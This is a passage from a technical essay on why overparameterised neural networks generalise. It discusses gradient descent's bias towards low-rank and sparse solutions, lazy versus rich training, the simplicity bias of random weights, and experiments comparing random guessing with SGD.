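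where $g_r$ is the pull on pattern $r$. The derivation assumes gradient flow and layers that are balanced in size at the start, which is approximately true when all the weights start near zero. With one layer, size has no effect on growth. With two, growth is proportional to size, as in the squared-weight model. With three, it is proportional to $\sigma^{4/3}$, so large patterns gain even more. Repeating the earlier calculation with three layers, a start of one millionth and pulls in the ratio 2 to 1, the second pattern reaches only about 0.000008 when the first reaches 1, compared with 0.001 for two layers. A second equation describes how the patterns rotate, and they stop rotating only when they line up with the patterns in the gradient.

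Experiments support this picture. Gunasekar and colleagues generated 50-by-50 matrices of rank 2 and took 300 random measurements of each. Gradient descent on full-sized factors, using small steps and starting near zero, recovered the matrices well. Gradient descent on the matrix entries also fitted the measurements but did not recover the matrices. Arora and colleagues completed 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. Three or four layers did much better than two when few entries were known, but every depth did well when many were known.

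Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from a vanishingly small initialisation finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The conjecture fails in the two-by-two example. Filling the blank with 1 gives a nuclear norm of 4 and filling it with 4 gives a nuclear norm of 5, but gradient descent on the factors fills it with 4 because that solution has lower rank. Arora and colleagues also found that in larger matrices, when data were scarce, gradient descent reached solutions with a lower effective rank even though their nuclear norm was higher.

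Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, refuted the conjecture with counterexamples. They also argued that, under reasonable assumptions, two-layer gradient flow from an infinitesimal start is equivalent to Greedy Low-Rank Learning, a procedure that fits the data as well as it can at one rank before adding another pattern. Learning therefore goes in steps. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time while the next pattern grows from almost nothing, then drops suddenly.

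Gunasekar and colleagues could prove the case in which the measurement matrices commute. These matrices share one set of patterns, and from a suitable start, training changes only the sizes of those patterns in the learned matrix. Gradient descent therefore selects among fixed patterns, and a simple norm describes the result. When the measurement matrices don't commute, the patterns can rotate, and the norm no longer predicts where training ends.

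Gradient descent may not favour low-rank solutions in nonlinear networks. Vardi describes a proof that gradient flow does not favour low-rank weight matrices in some simple two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Even for a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error, no non-trivial rule of the form "gradient descent minimises this quantity" can be exactly right. The best proven result is that the solution is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

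### Lazy and rich training

So far, small starts have produced sparse or low-rank solutions. Large starts do something different, and the squared-weight model can show the whole range. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, allow negative weights by writing each component as a difference, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, with every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starting at $\alpha$. The model's output then starts at zero whatever $\alpha$ is. On the two-weight problem, gradient flow ends at these solutions:

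| Starting size $\alpha$ | Final $(w_1, w_2)$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.001 | (0.00, 2.50) |

With a large start the layered model behaves like the ordinary linear one and finds the shortest solution. With a small start it finds the sparse one. Woodworth and colleagues proved that for every $\alpha$ the endpoint is the interpolating solution that minimises an explicit function:

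$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right)$$

For small $z$, $q$ is close to $z^2/4$, so a large $\alpha$ gives a penalty on squared size. For large $z$, $q$ grows like $|z| \log |z|$, so a tiny $\alpha$ gives a penalty close to the sum of absolute values.

The network itself changes much less when $\alpha$ is large than when it is small. With $\alpha = 10$, training makes $w_2$ equal to 2 by moving $u_2$ from 10 to 10.05 and $v_2$ from 10 to 9.95, so the output's sensitivity to each of these weights changes by only half a percent. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $u_2$ grows more than 1,500-fold, and the output's sensitivity to $u_2$ grows with it.

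In the first case one can replace the network with a linear approximation around its initial weights $w_0$:

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

The vector $\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$ has one entry per weight and states how much the output on $x$ would change if that weight changed slightly. These entries act as features of the input, and they depend only on the initial weights. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs look in terms of these features:

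$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x')$$

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the network stays close to this linear approximation throughout. Lazy training only changes the weight of each initial feature, while rich training changes the features themselves and the kernel.

Chizat and colleagues showed that lazy behaviour depends on a model's scale. Multiplying almost any smooth model by a large enough constant makes it lazy, provided its initial output is close to zero. Earlier work had found lazy behaviour in extremely wide networks, which suggested that width was the cause. Width matters because standard initialisation increases a network's effective scale as it gets wider.

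The difference is easiest to see when the right features are known. Chizat and colleagues generated data with a "teacher" network of three neurons and trained larger "student" networks on it. The students' neurons moved to point in the teacher's three directions when their starting weights were small, but hardly moved when those weights were large, even though the network still fitted the training data. With 100-dimensional inputs, larger starting weights led to higher test error.

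There is a theoretical reason to expect large gaps between the rich and lazy solutions. Woodworth and colleagues explain that, in the squared-weight model, if the true rule uses only $r$ of $d$ inputs, the rich solution needs on the order of $r \log d$ examples, whereas the lazy solution needs on the order of $d$. If 5 out of a million inputs matter, the rich solution needs a feasible number of examples and the lazy solution needs an enormous number.

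Ordinary networks seem to start near the edge of the lazy regime. Woodworth and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, multiplying a standard initialisation by various factors. Every network fitted the training data. Test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, with the random hidden layer frozen, gave 2.7%, so the lazy networks gained little over random features. The standard initialisation lay just outside the lazy regime, both in this network and in a deeper one trained on CIFAR-10. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that starting there is a good compromise, because smaller initialisations can generalise better but take longer to train.

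### Is the solution already in the tangent space?

John Wentworth, who had doubted that random networks contain dog recognisers, used the linear approximation to propose a different kind of candidate. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* he defines the parameter tangent space as the set of all functions that the linear approximation can produce:

$$f_{w_0}(x) + \Delta w \cdot \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \quad \text{for some change of weights } \Delta w$$

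On his account, these functions are the lottery tickets. The random initial weights determine the set, the data rule out every member that does not fit, and SGD in effect picks one of the rest at random. No neuron needs to recognise dogs at the start, as long as some combination of the initial sensitivities does.

The proposal depends on large networks being approximately lazy, and Wentworth said that the linear approximation works quite well in practice. A commenter on the post suggested testing this directly by finding the best solution within the tangent space and comparing it with the trained network. Another replied that researchers had done this, and that the linear versions did worse, though not by a lot, on problems that were not especially hard.

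Chizat and colleagues found a much larger shortfall on CIFAR-10. They widened two standard image networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, and trained each normally and in the lazy regime. VGG-11 labelled 89.7% of the test images correctly with normal training and 61.7% with lazy training. The ResNet labelled 91.0% correctly with normal training and 56.7% with lazy training.

Fixed features probably reduce accuracy less than those numbers suggest. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training data, so much of their error came from failing to fit the data. A linearised network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4%, and a method using random features that were not the network's own had reached 84.2%. Fixed features can therefore classify small photographs fairly well. But in these experiments the functions near a standard network's initial weights performed much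 worse than the ones that ordinary training found, and Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to be behind the main successes of deep learning.

The word "already" would also be misleading even if the approximation were perfect. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 1.65 million weights, and hence 1.65 million tangent features, for 50,000 images. As long as the feature vectors of different images are linearly independent, the tangent space contains a function that fits any labels, including random ones. As with the subnetworks discussed earlier, picking out the right function takes the information in the labels, so its presence in the tangent space means little. A lazy network starts with the features and the notion of similarity they define, and training sets the coefficients from the data.

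Chizat and colleagues attribute the lazy networks' low training accuracy to poor conditioning, meaning that some combinations of features affect the output so weakly that gradient descent would need an impractical number of steps to use them. Gradient descent can therefore fail to learn a function in practice even when that function is in the tangent space.

The last objection, raised in the comments on Wentworth's post, seems to me the most serious for his account. In the tangent-space model, the function each neuron computes does not change during training, so the model cannot explain how networks learn new features.

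The rich networks in the teacher-student experiment acquired new features. The same happens in the matrix example when the pattern turns from $(0.79, 0.62)$ to $(0.45, 0.89)$.

### Noise and large steps

Most of the theorems above describe gradient descent that uses all the data at every step and takes very small steps. Real training uses random batches and fairly large steps, and either could further bias training towards certain solutions.

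The noise from random batches cannot be essential to every preference of gradient descent. In the separable problem of Soudry and colleagues, SGD and full-batch gradient descent went to the same maximum-margin direction, and the low-rank preference in matrix factorisation needs no noise. According to an old argument, though, noise is the main reason that networks generalise. It should knock the weights out of narrow ("sharp") minima of the loss, and many researchers believe that wide ("flat") minima generalise better.

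In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), the best-known test on realistic networks, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained modern image networks on CIFAR-10 using the full dataset for every step. They reached accuracy comparable to SGD's, but only after adding explicit regularisation to replace the noise from random batches. Random batches are therefore not necessary on this task, though they may still have an effect.

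In some models, noise clearly changes the solution. Vardi describes work on squared-weight networks in which adding new random errors to the labels at each step led SGD to sparse solutions, even when the initial weights were large. Without the noise, the same initial weights would have led to the lazy solution. The initial scale alone therefore does not determine whether training will be lazy or rich.

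Large step sizes rule out some solutions. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights cannot settle there.

In the plain two-weight model, every solution has the same curvature, 10, so the step size cannot favour one over another. With squared weights, the curvature is $8w_1 + 32w_2$, which varies along the line of solutions: it is 40 at $(5, 0)$, 72 at $(1, 2)$ and 80 at $(0, 2.5)$. At a step size of 0.03, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds about 67, which rules out $(0, 2.5)$, the solution that a small start favours. The effects of large steps and a small start conflict here, but they can also agree. Vardi cites a squared-weight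 problem with different data in which large steps led to the sparse solution and small steps to the shortest one.

This kind of exclusion is more like the filter in guess and check than like growth, because it rejects finished solutions that are too sharp and adds nothing to their content. Real networks often train right at the limit. Vardi reports experiments by Cohen and colleagues, across several architectures and tasks, in which the curvature rose during training until it reached $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. They named this the edge of stability. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Standard convergence proofs assume that the curvature stays below the limit, so they do not cover this part of training.

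## Random weights already favour simple functions

Some of a network's inductive bias is present before gradient descent begins. Random weights produce some functions far more often than others, and in most common designs the frequent ones are simple. Even a learner that only picked among random networks would therefore favour simple functions.

### Many weight settings, one function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights:

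$$\mathcal{M}: w \mapsto f_w$$

Many settings of a network's weights give the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does changing the weights into a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero.

This redundancy is much greater for some functions than for others. For example, if each weight in the small network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$ can be −1, 0 or 1, there are nine possible settings. Five compute the zero function, two compute $f(x) = x$ and two compute $f(x) = -x$. If the network instead multiplies its input by ten such weights in turn, 98% of the settings compute the zero function.

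Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain why random weights favour simple functions by analogy with written descriptions. Suppose a 100-bit string specifies a function, and everything after the first end marker is ignored. A function with a 20-bit description leaves the other 80 bits free, so $2^{80}$ strings specify it. Only $2^{10}$ strings specify a function with a 90-bit description. If all strings are equally likely, the first function is about $10^{21}$ times as likely as the second.

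Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, almost all of which this network can compute. They drew up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, even one repeat would be extraordinary. Instead, the function of rank $r$ appeared with a probability close to

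$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

For complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a Lempel-Ziv measure. It writes out a function's 128 outputs as a string and scores how well a standard compression method can shorten it. Repetitive strings score low and irregular ones high. All the frequent functions had low scores, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

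$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for every function. The bound only limits how common a complex function can be, so a simple function may still be rare. Other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, also correlated with probability. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights made very little difference.

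### Which designs have the bias

Not all neural networks have this bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) fed a grid of two-dimensional inputs to untrained networks and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They scored each image by the average frequency of its component waves, the average order of its component polynomials, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three scores agreed closely.

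Almost every random ReLU network was simple, whatever its depth and weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Width had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers in language models do, raised complexity. An untrained GPT-2, which combines several of these parts, still generated fairly compressible sequences.

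Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

A bias towards simplicity can also hurt generalisation. In one task, the label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of integers by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors made the label alternate faster as the sum increased. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only with divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the inputs to each activation.

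In one experiment that bears directly on selection, they started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simplicity, and the trained networks did not compute complex functions. So the bias comes from the map from parameters to functions, which is the same before and after training, and not from preserving the function the network computes at initialisation.

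### How strong the bias has to be

A random network is more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one, but there are fewer simple functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity.

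A slightly weaker bias gives a very different result. If the probability of a function were proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$, a particular function of complexity 100 would be about a trillion times rarer than one of complexity 50. But there would be $2^{50}$ times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they would be about a thousand times more common.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this with ten-layer tanh networks on the same 128 inputs, again using Lempel-Ziv complexity. They varied $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random weights. A small $\sigma_w$ puts the network in an ordered regime, where differences between similar inputs shrink from layer to layer. A large $\sigma_w$ puts it in a chaotic regime, where those differences grow until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

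At $\sigma_w = 1$ the bias was close to that of ReLU networks, and the levels of complexity were about equally likely. At $\sigma_w = 8$, well into the chaotic regime, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions as a group were much more likely than simple ones. Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks to fit 64 of the inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. The chaotic network did much worse than the other when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked uniformly among all functions that fit the training inputs did no better than chance.

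Larger starting weights also change the path of gradient descent and can make training lazy, which is a confound. To partly address this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. This calculation involves no optimiser, but it predicted the main features of the complexities that SGD reached in both networks.

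On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger $\sigma_w$ and more layers also led to worse generalisation. The complexity measure there was the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely packed a network's decision boundaries are. These systems were too large for the same calculation, so the confound remains.

### Why most networks that fit should generalise

Buzaglo and colleagues proved a theorem that links redundancy to accuracy on new data. They assume that a small "teacher" network gives the correct yes-or-no label for every input. The "student" is a wider network of the same depth, whose weights each take one of $Q$ values, including zero. A random student has weights drawn uniformly from those values.

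The student computes the teacher's function whenever some of its neurons copy the teacher's and receive no input from the student's other neurons. Each copying neuron must have the teacher's weights on its connections from other copying neurons, and zeros on the rest. The weights into all other neurons can take any value.

For example, suppose the teacher has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and one output, while the student's hidden layers have 1,000 neurons each. The student has 1,103,001 weights, but only 12,021 of them need particular values. With $Q = 4$, the probability $\tilde p$ that a random student matches the teacher is therefore at least $4^{-12{,}021}$, or about $10^{-7{,}237}$.

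That is tiny, but bad students that fit the data are rarer still once there are enough examples. A student that is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs fits $N$ independent examples with probability at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Averaged over possible training sets, bad students that fit take up at most that share of all weight settings. Copies of the teacher always fit, and their share is at least $\tilde p$. Therefore

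$$\Pr(\text{a random student that fits has error} \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\varepsilon N}}{\tilde p}$$

For an error of 10% in the example, the bound gives no guarantee until $N$ reaches about 166,600. At 167,000 training examples, the chance of drawing a bad student is below $10^{-15}$. The student still has more than six weights per training example, and a bound that counted all its weights would require about 15 million training examples. Buzaglo and colleagues also show that if each neuron has an extra weight that multiplies its whole input, setting that weight to zero switches the neuron off. The number of training examples their bound requires then falls to about 71,000.

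*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes guess and check as choosing from about $1/\tilde p$ candidates. In the example, that choice could take 24,042 bits, compared with 2.2 million to specify all the student's weights, so redundancy cuts the bits the data must supply by about 99%. But writing out the teacher's 1,131 weights would take only 2,262 bits. By the theorem's count, picking out a solution among random students takes more information than describing one, so the solution was not available before training in any useful sense.

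### Continuous weights and wrong labels

An exact copy of the teacher has probability zero when weights can be any real number. Buzaglo and colleagues handled continuous weights only in two-layer networks, and only if the training points lie at least a minimum angle from the teacher's boundaries. Madhow and Wang extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly between $-M$ and $M$.

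In this construction, the copied weights can vary over small intervals around the teacher's values. The spare neurons have strongly negative biases (the constants added before the activation), so ReLU sets their outputs to zero. Their outgoing weights therefore have no effect and can take any value. Together, these weight settings form a region of weight space with nonzero volume, in which every network nearly matches the teacher.

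If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a random fitting network of width $W$ and depth $D$ has, with high probability, an error of at most order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and the formula omits logarithms and factors that depend on the number of inputs and outputs. "Error" means the chance that a prediction on a new input is off by more than a chosen tolerance. The factor $d$ appears because the effect of a small change to the weights can grow exponentially with depth, so the intervals must shrink to match.

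With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. But the omitted factors greatly increase the number of examples required. For ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, the full theorem requires about 72 million examples to guarantee an error of 10%, or eight times the number of weights, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. The required number of examples grows in proportion to $W$ and the number of weights grows in proportion to $W^2$, so the guarantee covers networks with more weights than examples only when they are very wide. At a width of 100,000, it requires about 7 billion examples for 90 billion weights.

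The theorem also covers the case where an adversary has altered $m$ training labels. The proof adds neurons that produce narrow spikes at the altered points, so a fairly small network can fit all the training labels and still be right almost everywhere else. This changes $wD$ in the bound to $wD + m$. If a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, the error bound is at least of order $W$ times that fraction. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, the bound can be useful only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

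### Testing the premises

Nobody knows whether a small enough teacher network exists for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, so they calculated how small a perfect teacher would have to be for their bound to account for ResNet18's 30% error on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million labelled photographs. It would need to have about 241,000 weights, or about 60 kilobytes at the two bits per weight they assume. It seems unlikely that so small a network could label every image correctly. They can allow an imperfect teacher, but the number of examples needed then grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. Madhow and Wang also allow targets that no network matches exactly, such as a function that jumps from 0 to 1, if small networks come close on most inputs.

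Most interpolating solutions can be poor without a small explanation and plenty of data. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) analyse linear classifiers on noisy data with few examples per dimension. Even the best direction mislabels some points, and a linear classifier lacks the redundancy of a layered network. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the training data have nearly the same error. In their numerical comparisons, gradient descent does better than this typical classifier over a wide range of settings. They conclude that good interpolating classifiers are extremely rare in this setting, although the typical one improves with a stronger signal or more data.

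The simplicity bias depends less on the weight distribution than on how weights determine functions. In Madhow and Wang's bound, the range $M$ appears only inside a logarithm. But in the comparison with written descriptions, allowing each valid description only once, with nothing after the end marker, removes the redundancy and therefore the bias. The white-noise network of Teney and colleagues is a practical example without this bias.

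The theorem also applies to chaotic networks with rounded weights, because it covers any activation that is zero at zero, including tanh, and any set of $Q$ weight values that includes zero, however large those values are. These networks therefore also generalise, given enough data. But with the 64 examples used by Mingard and colleagues, the bound can guarantee at most 10% error only for target functions that random weights produce at least once in about 600 draws. By the formula of Valle Pérez and colleagues, only the six or so most common functions qualify in a ReLU network. The theorem cannot explain why the less chaotic network did well on other simple targets.

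Nobody can test the prediction directly at scale, because guess and check could take $10^{7{,}237}$ draws even in the small example above. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) reports a successful test of a related bound, but on small networks without activation functions. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 training images, but they used a more efficient sampler and restricted the weights to ±1. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradient descent, which does not draw uniformly from the networks that fit. For example, when Das and colleagues ran SGD from large starting weights, the networks fitted the training images but did badly on new ones.

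## Random guessing compared with gradient descent

According to the volume hypothesis, nearly all the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so almost any way of fitting the data would find a good solution, and gradient descent would need no special preference for one. Several groups have tested this by replacing gradient descent with guess and check and comparing the results. Their findings seem contradictory, partly because people use the same name for different claims.

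### What the hypothesis claims

Let $P$ be the distribution that initial weights come from, and let the volume of a set of weight settings be its probability under $P$. In the version that Pakman and colleagues use, most of the volume that fits the data generalises well:

$$P(\text{low test error} \mid \text{zero training error}) \approx 1$$

Guess and check samples from exactly this conditional distribution, so it tests the claim directly. The formula does not involve gradient descent, but it depends on the true labels through the test error, so the claim can hold for one task and fail for another with the same network. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard large good volumes as a consequence of the simplicity bias of random weights rather than as a basic explanation.

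The basin version is about gradient descent. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) state it roughly as the claim that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's volume. This could be true even if networks in the largest regions generalised badly.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches a given solution, which is different from a low-loss region. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) argued that good minima have much larger basins than poor ones. But a basin's volume is the chance that training ends there, so this is close to saying again that training finds good minima. One can measure the volume of a low-loss region without running the optimiser from every starting point, so a prediction based on that volume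 could turn out wrong.

Finally, there is the claim that SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler. For a training set $S$ and a function $f$ that fits it, guess and check returns $f$ with probability

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that they fit $S$. If $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$ is the chance that SGD ends at $f$, the claim is that the two probabilities are about equal.

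In the two-weight model with Gaussian starting weights, random guessing and gradient descent end with exactly the same distribution of weights. Neither learns anything about the input $(2, -1)$, because the part of the solution perpendicular to the training data stays as random as it was at the start. SGD can therefore sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior even when random interpolators generalise badly.

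### Sampling functions and sampling weights

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two probabilities on two-class problems, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. They defined a function as one way of labelling the test set. For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, usually stopping at the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each function came up. Estimating $P_B$ by guess and check would have been far too slow, so they used a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide.

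The probabilities agreed well for several architectures and for SGD variants such as Adam. $P_B$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD usually found functions from the tiny fraction with high $P_B$. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias of random weights is the main reason networks generalise, and that the optimiser makes second-order differences.

This is good evidence that SGD and random sampling favour similar functions, but "second-order" is a broad term. A million trained networks are too few to measure the probability of functions that SGD finds less than once in a million runs, and modest differences in probability among the common functions can still change the average accuracy. The infinite-width approximation is another weakness. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it does not apply to practical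 networks.

A stronger claim is that SGD samples the weights themselves from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and a simple valley in the loss shows why. Suppose its curvature is 1 in one direction and 4 in another. A Bayesian posterior that weights each setting by $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is twice as wide in the shallow direction. Under gradient flow, a spread that starts equal in both directions shrinks as $e^{-ht}$ in a direction of curvature $h$, so by time 3 it is about 8,100 times as wide in the shallow direction. They therefore fall back on the basin version, which doesn't cover where in a basin the weights end up.

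### Guessing on two-class images

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check to train LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, to separate two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They repeatedly drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network labeled all the training images correctly. They used only 2 to 32 training images because the number of guesses needed grows so fast with each added image. Coin flips would get 16 two-class labels all right once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion.

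Chiang and colleagues reported that guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to SGD's. The architecture did not guarantee this result, since the same network could fit the training images and mislabel the test images. But they compared only networks with similar losses, and they acknowledge in their slides that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses. The guessed networks in the comparison were therefore filtered twice, first for labeling the training images correctly and then for low loss, which few of them had.

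Peleg and Hein traced much of the remaining agreement to the starting weights. With each method, they produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang's uniform weights, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's weights to its size, SGD rose to 96.3% while guess and check stayed the same.

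In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling one layer's weights doubles the output without changing its sign. Guess and check uses only the sign, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect it, but scale does affect SGD. Weights between −1 and 1 give LeNet large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. Training then stalls with the decision boundary still close to those images, so the original experiment in effect compared guessing with SGD that stopped early.

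The other problem was how to compare losses. Once a ReLU network fits its data, scaling up the weights can make its loss arbitrarily small, so a fair comparison has to remove the effect of scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. Peleg and Hein argue that this product overstates how sensitive the output is to the input, by an amount that varies with the network's width. They instead divided the output by the largest sensitivity they could find on the training and test images. At a fixed loss, guess and check improved with width under Chiang and colleagues' normalisation but got worse under Peleg and Hein's.

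Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which avoids this dispute. Across LeNet, a plain network and a small residual network, widening the network improved accuracy with SGD but hardly changed it with guess and check. The chance that a random network fitted the data also stayed about the same. So the benefit of width came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins as the networks widened. Adding layers lowered accuracy with guess and check, while accuracy with SGD either fell too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, and they don't claim it would hold with more data.

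### Estimating volumes without guessing

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) studied a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. It used a method from physics to estimate volumes of parameter space far too small to find by random sampling. Entropy here means the logarithm of such a volume. Among networks with no training errors, those with very high test accuracy filled most of the volume.

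Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks with methods from molecular simulation. At low training loss, the typical network usually generalised at least as well as one trained by SGD, the reverse of what Peleg and Hein had found. The advantage was stronger in narrow networks, and in one task it had faded by the time the width reached 1,000 neurons. A follow-up, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reports a larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. There, gradient-based optimisers can reduce the loss so quickly that the network gets trapped in a solution that does not generalise.

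Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and measured the volumes at several training-set sizes. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1, so that volume became a matter of counting. Their base model has 75,958 weights and therefore about $10^{22{,}866}$ settings. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The Wang-Landau method estimates $g$ with a random walk:

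1. Start with the same estimate of $g$ for every pair $(A, Q)$.
2. Flip a few weights at random (three to nine in these experiments) and compute the new accuracies $(A', Q')$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\left(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\right)$, and otherwise go back.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ at the current pair by a factor $f$, which is 2.718 at first.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace $f$ with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue, until $f$ is almost 1.

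Suppose there are only two pairs, and one has a thousand times as many settings as the other. At first the walk spends nearly all its time at the larger pair. Each visit raises that pair's estimate, which makes the walk more likely to leave and less likely to return. The visits even out once the larger pair's estimate is a thousand times the smaller pair's, so the estimates then give the correct ratio of settings.

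To make the calculation feasible, Pakman and colleagues allowed at most five training errors and looked only at a window of test accuracies around the peak. Several walks covered overlapping parts of the window and exchanged networks. Even so, each run with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours. Among networks with no training errors, the count fell away so steeply on either side of the peak that a random interpolator would almost certainly have close to the peak accuracy. These were the results for the base model on MNIST, with all ten digits, against versions of full-batch gradient descent and SGD adapted to binary weights:

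| Training images | Random interpolators | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's lead over random interpolators shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. Gradient descent did better with 300 images than random sampling did with 600. Results were similar for two other networks, one deeper and one wider, and for a second dataset of clothing pictures, with gradient descent still 5.4 to 13.5 points ahead at 600 images. But in the deeper network on MNIST, the lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images.

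A lead in percentage points also has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 images, random interpolators in the base model made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. As the number of images grew, this ratio rose in all three networks on MNIST but fell in all three on the clothing pictures. So it is unclear whether random sampling would catch up with enough data.

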